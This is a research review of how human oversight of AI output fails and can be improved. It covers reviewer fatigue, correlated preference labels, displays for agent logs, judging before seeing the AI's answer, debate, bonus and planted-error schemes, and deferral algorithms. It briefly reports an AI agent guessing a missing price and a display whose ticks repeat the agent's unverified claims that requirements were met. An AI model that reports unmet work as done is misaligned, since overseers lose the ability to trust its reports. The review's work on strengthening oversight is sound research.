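The shift survives even if every reviewer errs independently, and shared conditions can make it harder to detect. Reviewers who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material may make similar mistakes, so their labels carry less independent information. If judgements within groups of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, each label is worth only 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] of an independent one. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, one label from each of 1,000 reviewers provides about as much information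 as 48 independent labels. The standard error of a preference rate near 50% rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a developer would struggle to notice a shift of 3 points. Testing the reward model on further labels from the same workforce would not reveal the shift either, because those labels would contain it too.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference labellers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers. They predict that distressed reviewers will favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation and delay practical advice, and that this preference will grow with exposure to upsetting material. Only companies that hold reviewers' records can test this prediction directly.

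The proposed pilot measures the style of answers from three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show that the measurements work, but not that tired or hurried reviewers caused any difference in style. The model is especially unsuitable for studying the effects of human strain because an AI supplied preference ratings for its training.

### Three annotators and a falling rate of agreement

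*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear decline in agreement between labellers over time, though in a different kind of labelling. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. They did a short training batch and then seven main batches. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last.

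Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches. The rise was consistent for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but attentive labelling can also produce runs this long. Putting the final dataset's labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6 on average. If a batch happened to contain 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be about 1.85.

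A rival explanation for the falling agreement is that the students labelled the same tweets further apart in time. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Such delays became more common in later batches, which coincided with tests and the end of term, so deadlines may have both spread out the work and distracted the students. Students who labelled the same tweets within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking. The software hid their labels from each other, but conversation could have raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

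Working speed did not explain the decline. The students sped up early, while agreement was still high, and tweets they agreed on took about as long as those they disagreed on. Speed was also a poor warning sign in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The fastest of its seven annotators took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories and kept a steady pace over 60 pairs. Leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some much slower annotators.

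Falling agreement suggests noise more than a shared bias, since three people who drifted the same way would still agree. A study of only three students can't show how common either problem is.

### Estimating each reviewer's consistency

If carelessness varies between people, a developer can try to estimate it and give careful reviewers more weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits a β for each worker, from 1 (ideal) through 0 (random) to −1 (systematically reversed). The algorithm starts with rough scores, estimates how well each worker's choices match those scores, recalculates the scores with those estimates, and repeats.

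On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, this method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, which left little room for improvement. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate and their method held up much better. Its advantage shrank when there were few comparisons for estimating each worker's β.

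A single β per worker cannot represent someone who is careful in the morning and careless by evening. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight, but this works only if most comparisons are reliable. Any method that scores reviewers by their agreement with the others has the same weakness. If most reviewers favour polished answers, one who checks the citations will appear unreliable, and an algorithm that allows negative values of β may even reverse that person's labels. Only outside evidence, such as pairs with known answers, can expose an error that most reviewers share.

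Differences in taste also cause problems. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's labels fits the model to an average reviewer who matches no actual person. A reviewer with unusual but stable preferences may then look careless.

The form of carelessness also matters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out two common formulas. One multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a consistency parameter, β, and the other gives each reviewer a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of the true preference. Guessing on 30% of items amounts to a 15% chance of reversal. At a gap of 1, reviewers then prefer the better response 66% of the time, the same rate as with a β of 0.67. At a gap of 3, the reversal formula gives 82% and the scaling formula gives 88%. The reversal formula better fits a reviewer who guesses on some items without reading them, while the scaling formula may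 fit one who reads everything a little less closely. A developer who assumes the wrong formula will misjudge large gaps.

### Learning from response times

Response times could help to separate care from strength of preference. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices between two options, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one of them. A higher threshold means more caution. In the version used by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*,

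P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aΔ))  and  average time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ).

A cautious reviewer (a = 2) facing a gap of 0.5 and a hasty one (a = 1) facing a gap of 1 both choose the better answer 88% of the time. But the cautious reviewer takes four times as long, so only their response times distinguish them.

Sawarni and colleagues' main method sets the threshold to 1. Suppose the true gap is 1, but a reviewer hurries, so the threshold is really 0.5. A developer who assumed a threshold of 1 would infer a gap of 0.5 from choices alone. With response times, the method gives a gap of 2, because it treats fast choices as signs of strong preference. If everyone hurried equally on everything, all the gaps would grow by the same factor and the ranking of answers would not change. The ranking could change if reviewers hurried only on long answers or late in a shift.

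Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the threshold from the data instead. They prove that choices and response times together can recover a population's average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice, provided that everyone has the same threshold. In a test on real choices between money now and more money later, their estimate was slightly closer to the average preference than one based on choices alone (a similarity of about 0.998 against 0.993 or 0.994, where 1 is perfect). But if thresholds vary, the estimate converges to the least cautious person's threshold. They accept that this is "not harmless" and suggest a separate estimate for each observable group, such as each type of task. They also note that standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

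A less demanding method uses only the order of the response times. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume that a reviewer's faster choices reflect stronger preferences, and compare times only within similar groups, such as one person's labels. In simulations, their method matched plain Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data, but the response times were simulated too. Comparing each person only with themselves removes differences between fast and slow readers, but it does not help if someone speeds up out of boredom, because their later choices will then look like stronger preferences.

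### How much a wrong model of the reviewer matters

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which an algorithm inferred from people's actions what they wanted. Wrongly assuming that people were merely noisy harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values, though the proof relies on a contrived pattern of behaviour. Under a further assumption, they showed that the expected square of this error is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of people lowers the bound.

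Both papers deal with actions rather than comparisons of answers, but the reassuring result depends on an assumption that matters for hurried reviewers too. It assumes that people's choices respond to every value the algorithm is trying to learn. A reviewer who never checks citations makes the same choices however much they care about accuracy, so the result does not guarantee that the algorithm will learn how much they value it.

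## Changing the review task and the reviewer's incentives

In the checking model, reviewers miss a share of defects equal to λκ / [q̂(c − R)]. An organisation can halve that share by halving the search time κ, doubling the believed defect rate q̂, or doubling what a reviewer stands to lose from a missed defect, c − R. Better displays are meant to shorten the search. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop them trusting it too readily, and bonuses increase what they stand to lose from a missed defect.

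### Displays that make errors easier to find

AI agents log their actions, but the logs are often too long to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present these logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

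In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work with the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent failed to find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

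The next study compared three ways to summarize an agent's finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time (minutes) |
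|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks could explain the differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the steps, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

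For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display, averaging just under four minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from judging two fewer correct answers to be wrong.

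People spent less time on the wrong answers, an average of 232 seconds instead of 262, but the study was too small to rule out chance. If the display did shorten the search by about an eighth, the model would predict only one or two fewer misses out of 11, a difference the study was also too small to detect.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. When participants missed an error, their confidence in their verdict averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that was marked as met in the agent's log, even if it had not been met. A tick is quick to read, but it only repeats the log, so it may lower reviewers' estimate of the defect rate without making any error easier to find.

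A display that is easier to read makes checking easier only when it leads reviewers to something that would look different if the answer were wrong. A link to the aquarium's own price list does this, and so did the highlighted maze paths, which ran through walls when the AI was wrong. Many participants in the last study could also redo the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand, and automated summaries would add their own mistakes.

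### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Rules that make people think before they accept a suggestion are called "cognitive forcing", and the most common is to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three rules worked about equally well. When the AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient, people under these rules followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time,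 compared with 8%. People without any AI did so 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, the rules did not change accuracy, which suggests that people also followed the AI's good advice less often. The improvement when the AI was wrong was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a similar trade-off among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. At face value, these figures mean that diagnosing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than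 a third of the time, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional verdicts, about 5% of those that disagreed with it. This independence helped them little because the AI was more accurate overall than they were.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 38% of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening. The others listened and gave their own verdict, then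 saw the AI's and could change their minds.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Their initial verdicts stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so the drop came from their revisions. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

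The gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it, although the change across blocks did differ significantly between the two groups. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, and they can't tell how much this contributed to the gap. The finding that judging first didn't help is harder to dismiss, because it should have helped most when the AI was wrong about everything.

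The physicians' beliefs about the AI offer a likely explanation. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible verdicts, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 86%.

A doctor who believes the advertised figure should therefore defer to the AI in six disagreements out of seven. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it has only a 20% chance of being right in a disagreement, and the doctor should usually keep their own verdict. Judging first gives the doctor an opinion to compare with the AI's but doesn't show how accurate the AI now is. The physicians' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They also became less confident in their own first verdicts, although those had not got worse.

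Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Judging first is also practical only for short decisions, because someone reviewing a 40-page report can't form an independent view of it without doing much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

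### Opposing arguments, research guides and debates

Reviewers may also need a more structured way to question the AI, especially on subjects where it has more knowledge than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested two simple methods on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right; its own answers were correct 75% of the time in both experiments.

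In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after a conversation with the AI. Half of them first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each possible answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the AI. But when the AI was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who had not. That comparison was unplanned and needs repeating, but the method takes few resources and did not make people noticeably less accurate when the AI was right.

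The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each read the AI's answers and reasoning for 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Legal, medical and language experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the result is stronger evidence against these lists than against guidance in general. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time.

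After their research, participants had become more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. To see why this is a bad sign, suppose that every wrong answer rests on ten claims, one of them false, and that a reviewer checks five. In half of the wrong answers the reviewer finds the false claim, and confidence in the answer should collapse. In the other half all five claims hold up, and confidence should rise from 75% to 86%. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should fall to 43%. It rose in the experiment, so people probably gave too much weight to each detail they confirmed, or overlooked evidence against the answer. (Online sources might also have been misleading on these particular questions.)

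Research of this kind violates the checking model's assumption that more time always improves the chance of finding the defect. Reviewers who look for confirmation can spend 20 minutes and end up trusting the AI more.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI does not. The AI models in all these experiments date from 2022 and 2023.

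In debate, a more ambitious method, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. One untested proposal would add a third AI to predict the judge's errors. This AI would learn from records of people's choices in psychology experiments and score each claim by how likely it is to exploit a known bias, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. If the score passed a threshold, the judge would either not see the claim or see it with a warning. Judges would rate the truth of every claim, so researchers could calculate their sensitivity (d′) claim by claim.

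A model that predicts people's choices in gambles and logic puzzles may not detect a misleading sentence in a long legal argument. If it flags too many sentences, the judge could miss a true claim that would have settled the debate. A fair test would compare its warnings with the same number placed at random, because any warning may make a judge read more carefully.

### Why bonuses get more expensive as AI improves

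Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that paying reviewers for good work becomes very expensive when the AI is rarely wrong. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employer pays a bonus b for every output that is correct after review. A careful check requires effort worth e to the reviewer and raises the chance of catching a defect, if there is one, by Δ. Since only a share q of outputs have a defect, the check raises the chance of a correct output by just qΔ. The reviewer gains from checking only if b × qΔ is at least e, so the bonus must be at least

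b = e / (qΔ).

The table assumes that a check takes effort worth $1 and finds every defect, while a reviewer who doesn't check finds none.

| Defect rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Average payment per output if paid for correct outputs | Average payment per output if paid only for defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |

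At a defect rate of 0.1%, the employer pays a $1,000 bonus for nearly every output to get a dollar's worth of effort from each review. The bonus has to be that large because the reviewer would collect it 999 times out of 1,000 without looking, so looking affects the payment only in the remaining case. The employer could recover the money by charging reviewers a large fee for each output, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

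Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't solve the problem. If the employer audits 5% of outputs and the defect rate is 1%, the bonus for a correct audited output must be $2,000. The average payment is still $100 per output, plus the cost of the audits. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that every payment proportional to accuracy has this weakness, whether accuracy is measured by spot checks or by agreement with other reviewers. More complicated rules, such as paying only when a whole batch is correct, might be cheaper. But if reviewers value each dollar equally, the payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q, so it has no upper limit as the AI improves.

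The proof does not rule out the scheme in the last column of the table, a bounty for each defect caught, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final output is right. At a defect rate of 0.1%, the bounty must also be $1,000, but the employer pays it only once per 1,000 outputs on average. Reviewers bear a large risk, because someone who carefully checks 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no defects and earning nothing. The employer also has to confirm every reported defect, and reviewers who underestimate the defect rate will think the bounty is not worth pursuing.

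The paradox also affects workers who choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to an AI. In the main example in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Dan delegates without checking because his own work is only ten percentage points more accurate than the AI's. Success is worth 14 units to him, and manual work would be the better choice if it were worth more than 15. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, that threshold rises to 30 units.

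According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation may respond by limiting its use of AI, accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If 1% of outputs have defects and they all fall in a recognisable tenth of the work, the defect rate in that tenth is 10%. A $10 bonus is then enough, and nobody needs to check the rest.

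### Planting errors

An employer can also stop relying on the AI to make mistakes and add some deliberately. Yin and colleagues propose replacing a random share r of outputs with "sentinels", outputs that the employer knows to be wrong, and paying a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. Reviewers know the rate and the bonus, but not which outputs are sentinels, so they have to treat every output as a possible one. The smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is then

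b = e / (rΔ),

which no longer depends on how often the AI is really wrong.

| Share of outputs with a planted error | Bonus for each one caught | Extra outputs to review per 1,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 10 |
| 5% | $20 | 53 |
| 10% | $10 | 111 |

When effort is worth $1, the average bonus is about $1 per output in every row. Planting more errors makes reviewers' pay steadier but takes more of their time. Yin and colleagues also treat effort as a matter of degree. In their simplest example, the share of errors a reviewer catches equals r × b, so with a 5% planting rate and a $10 bonus, reviewers would catch half the errors, whatever the AI's accuracy.

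The formula leaves out the work of creating planted errors and making sure that none gets into finished work. The vendor in Anthropic's experiment created them by changing only the text of a prompt. An employer that doesn't control the AI can instead add tasks that the AI is known to fail, but reviewers then see an unrepresentative mix of work.

The planted errors must also be as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the search time is one minute for planted errors and five for real ones. A reviewer who reads each output for three minutes will catch 95% of the planted errors but only 45% of the real ones. The employer will see an excellent record, and the bonus will give the reviewer almost no reason to read longer. Practice at spotting one kind of error also may not help with others, as the experiments with rare letters showed.

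Even without a bonus, planted errors can be used to measure how well reviewers are doing. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that executives who rely on human review should measure it this way. Estimating a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points requires around 100 planted errors, or 2,000 outputs if errors are planted in 5% of them. Reviewing that many is feasible for a team but slow for one person.

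The theory assumes that reviewers calculate their expected earnings, and none of these studies tested it on paid reviewers of AI output. Experiments with ordinary bonuses suggest that money helps only when reviewers can find the error by trying harder. In the maze study, a higher bonus reduced overreliance. Recchia and colleagues offered $15 per correct answer to the later recruits in their second group of freelancers, but people without the research guide were right 74% of the time with or without the offer. The later recruits also became more confident in wrong answers. Their instructions differed in other ways too. In the first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect, but the bonus gave them little reason to try harder because it depended on how well the same AI model later did when it imitated their way of questioning it.

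### Paying for preference labels

Planted errors need a known correct answer, which preference labels often lack because two careful people can prefer different responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to monitor preference labeling. One checks a reviewer's labels against an expert's. The other shows the reviewer the same pair of responses twice and checks whether they make the same choice.

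In their model, a reviewer judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. Suppose the reviewer always repeats a careful choice when shown the same pair again, but that choice matches the expert's only 75% of the time because tastes differ. The two measures then give these results.

| Share of pairs judged with care | Same choice both times | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
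| 70% | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The two better reviewers differ by 16 percentage points on repeated pairs but by only five when judged by the expert's labels, so an employer relying on the expert would need about 15 times as many checks. Real people are less consistent than this. If careful reviewers made the same choice only 80% of the time, the employer would need about four times as many.

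Repeated pairs catch guessing but not a stable shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. A reviewer who does this will be perfectly consistent and earn the full bonus. Shared habits like this damage training more than random mistakes do, so an employer that paid only for consistency could make its labels worse. Adding some pairs in which the answer known to be better is shorter or less polished would expose the habit.

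Liu and colleagues also compare two ways to base pay on the monitoring results: a fixed bonus for everyone above a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the score. Both do worse than an ideal contract based on the reviewer's true quality, because a limited number of checks gives a noisy score. They prove that with n checks this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for steadily rising pay and to 1/√(n log n) for a threshold bonus. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the shortfall by a factor of 100 with rising pay but only about 14 with a threshold bonus. These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they do not show which scheme is better when an employer can make only 20.

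The result also assumes that reviewers can vary their care by small degrees. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that a threshold bonus is best when people choose between a few distinct levels of effort. That may describe reviewers who either read an answer properly or not at all, as Lijo's AI reviewer did with its lookups. An employer would need to know which pattern its reviewers follow before choosing how to pay them.

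## Scheduling reviews and choosing which cases reach a person

An organisation can also change when people review and which cases reach them. In the checking model, rest helps only tired reviewers, but sending reviewers fewer cases can help even if they never tire, because they have more time for each case.

### Reading the same cases in opposite orders

The largest trial of a review schedule took place in England's breast screening programme, where two specialists read every woman's mammograms in batches of about 35. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the two should read each batch in opposite orders. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers at the start of a batch and 30% at the end, and their mistakes are independent. If they read in the same order, 1% of cancers at the start and 9% at the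 end get past both readers, an average of 5%. If they read in opposite orders, 3% get past both at either end.

Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering about 1.19 million women and 360 readers, for two of the readers to read in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). The trial was just large enough to rule out the benefit the researchers had hoped for, one extra cancer found per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. The two readers also disagreed no more often when they read in opposite orders, although they should have disagreed more if each was fresh for different women.

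Readers did not follow the planned order for about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. In most centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it. A more important limitation is that a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence about a whole afternoon of reading.

Within a batch, the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth, while the share in whom the reader found cancer stayed about the same.

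### Breaks, rotation and shift limits

Many of these readers went through several batches in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to track readers' performance as they read up to 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers found no significant fall in the number of cancers detected, and concluded that readers should choose their own breaks and be free to read up to 200 women's mammograms without one.

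Their estimate is more compatible with a decline than this conclusion suggests. The odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five women whose scans were read (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). That compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 women and about 8% over 200, where the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. The result is closer to that of a Norwegian study of 610,104 women than the researchers imply when they contrast the two. In the Norwegian study, cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. In both studies, readers seem to have become less willing to recall a woman, with little sign that they became less able to recognise a cancer.

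A break partly undid this change. The recall rate went back up to 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and to 5% after at least eight hours away. *The time course of cancer detection performance* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) had already reported a similar pattern among seven readers, whose recall rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. In the larger study, readers recalled about 14 more women per 1,000 just after a break than 200 women later but, on the best estimate, found less than one more cancer. A break may therefore lead reviewers of AI output to flag more without making them much better at telling good outputs from bad. The extra flags are worth having if a colleague can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but not if each false alarm delays a patient's treatment.

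Nobody assigned these breaks at random, and a reader who felt their attention slipping could stop. Recall rates fell in the same way in short and long sessions, so the fall was not caused by quicker, more confident readers working longer. But the records can't show how well readers would have done if they had been required to continue.

Short, fixed breaks are better supported for live monitoring, such as watching an AI agent act, than for checking finished work. Mackworth's observers kept up their performance when they rested regularly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite later laboratory experiments in which both chosen and imposed breaks reduced the decline in performance, though not every experiment found this. Breaks have made less difference to airport screeners, who control how long they look at each image. In the four-month study by Buser and colleagues, screeners who worked for up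 to an hour detected threats about as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

There is less evidence for task rotation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks, and between working with AI and without it, but they report no trial of this with reviewers of AI output. Mackworth's result is only partial support, because his observers rested between watches, while a reviewer who moves from refunds to insurance claims is still reviewing.

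The evidence on shift limits comes from hospital records. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review by Sian Taylor-Phillips and Chris Stinton, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their preliminary readings and the final ones rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and heavier workloads were both associated with more major discrepancies. Tiredness is a plausible cause, but patients may also differ in the last hours of a shift. Neither study shows at what length limiting a shift would start to help.

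An experiment on breaks would be more useful than further studies of work records. A radiologist who had studied how time of day affects mammogram reading suggested such an experiment to The Hospitalist. It would compare radiologists who read with and without scheduled breaks.

### Spreading the load between people

A team can also share out its work more evenly. Handel and colleagues found that emergency doctors ordered more routine tests and admitted more patients when they were busy. They also simulated a scheduling algorithm that took each doctor's current load into account. It changed which doctor treated each patient, but kept the same doctors on duty and gave each the same number of patients. In the simulation, doctors spent less time under very heavy loads, and were predicted to order fewer, better-targeted tests and admit fewer patients.

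Spreading work more evenly can help without extra staff because the heaviest loads do disproportionate damage. Handel and colleagues found that a doctor's first set of tests narrowed down the possible diagnoses 5% less in the busiest fifth of the time than in the quietest fifth, and much of that difference appeared only in the busiest fifth. Moving a difficult patient away from a doctor at peak load therefore helps more than the added work elsewhere hurts.

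Dividing a review queue evenly can reduce the number of missed defects. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects when they handle up to eight outputs an hour, and 30% when they handle twelve. Together they miss 25% of defects if one handles four outputs an hour and the other twelve, but 10% if each handles eight.

The simulation's accuracy depends on the effects that Handel and colleagues estimated from past records, and it predicts tests and admissions rather than wrong diagnoses. Doctors might also change how they work once an algorithm responds to their load, for example by keeping patients longer. A company could test the idea on its own reviewers by using load-based assignment only on randomly chosen days and planting the same errors on both kinds of day.

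### Learning when to ask a person

Software can also decide, case by case, whether to ask a person. In methods called learning to defer, a program estimates how likely the AI and the person are to be right about a case and gives it to whichever is more likely to be right. If the AI has an estimated 80% chance of being right and the person gets 90% of similar cases right, the case goes to the person. Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes.

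Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their method, FALCON, keeps a count, n, of the cases that the person has handled in the current session. The count goes up by one when a case goes to the person and stays the same when the AI decides. In slightly simplified notation, the person's accuracy rises during a warm-up,

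a(n) = a₀ + (a_peak − a₀)(n / n_peak)²,

and after n_peak cases it declines along an S-shaped curve,

a(n) = a_base + (a_peak − a_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))).

Accuracy starts at a₀, peaks at a_peak and ends near a_base. The decline reaches its halfway point at n_mid, and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example settings gives the following accuracy in a session of 100 cases.

| Cases the person has handled | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
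|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

If the AI were right on 80% of cases, the person would be the better choice until about the forty-fourth case. But comparing the two on each case separately leaves out the fact that every case sent to the person brings the decline closer. Using the person's best 40 cases on ones where the AI is already 95% sure would be wasteful. FALCON learns by trial and error, over many simulated sessions, to save the person for cases where the AI is weak.

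The organisation sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that people handle. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the AI decides about 40% of cases. If the share goes outside these limits during training, a penalty grows until it returns to the range. The lower limit keeps people involved even when the AI would score better without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over all possible splits of the work between the AI and the person, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method. In another test on one of the sets, its lead was 0.8 points when the person hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

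All the people in these tests were simulated, and they tired in the way FALCON assumes. In the set with the largest overall gain, their accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, a far steeper decline than anything in the mammography records. Every case tired them equally, and they were as likely to get an easy case wrong as a hard one. The results show that a program can make good use of an accurate fatigue curve.

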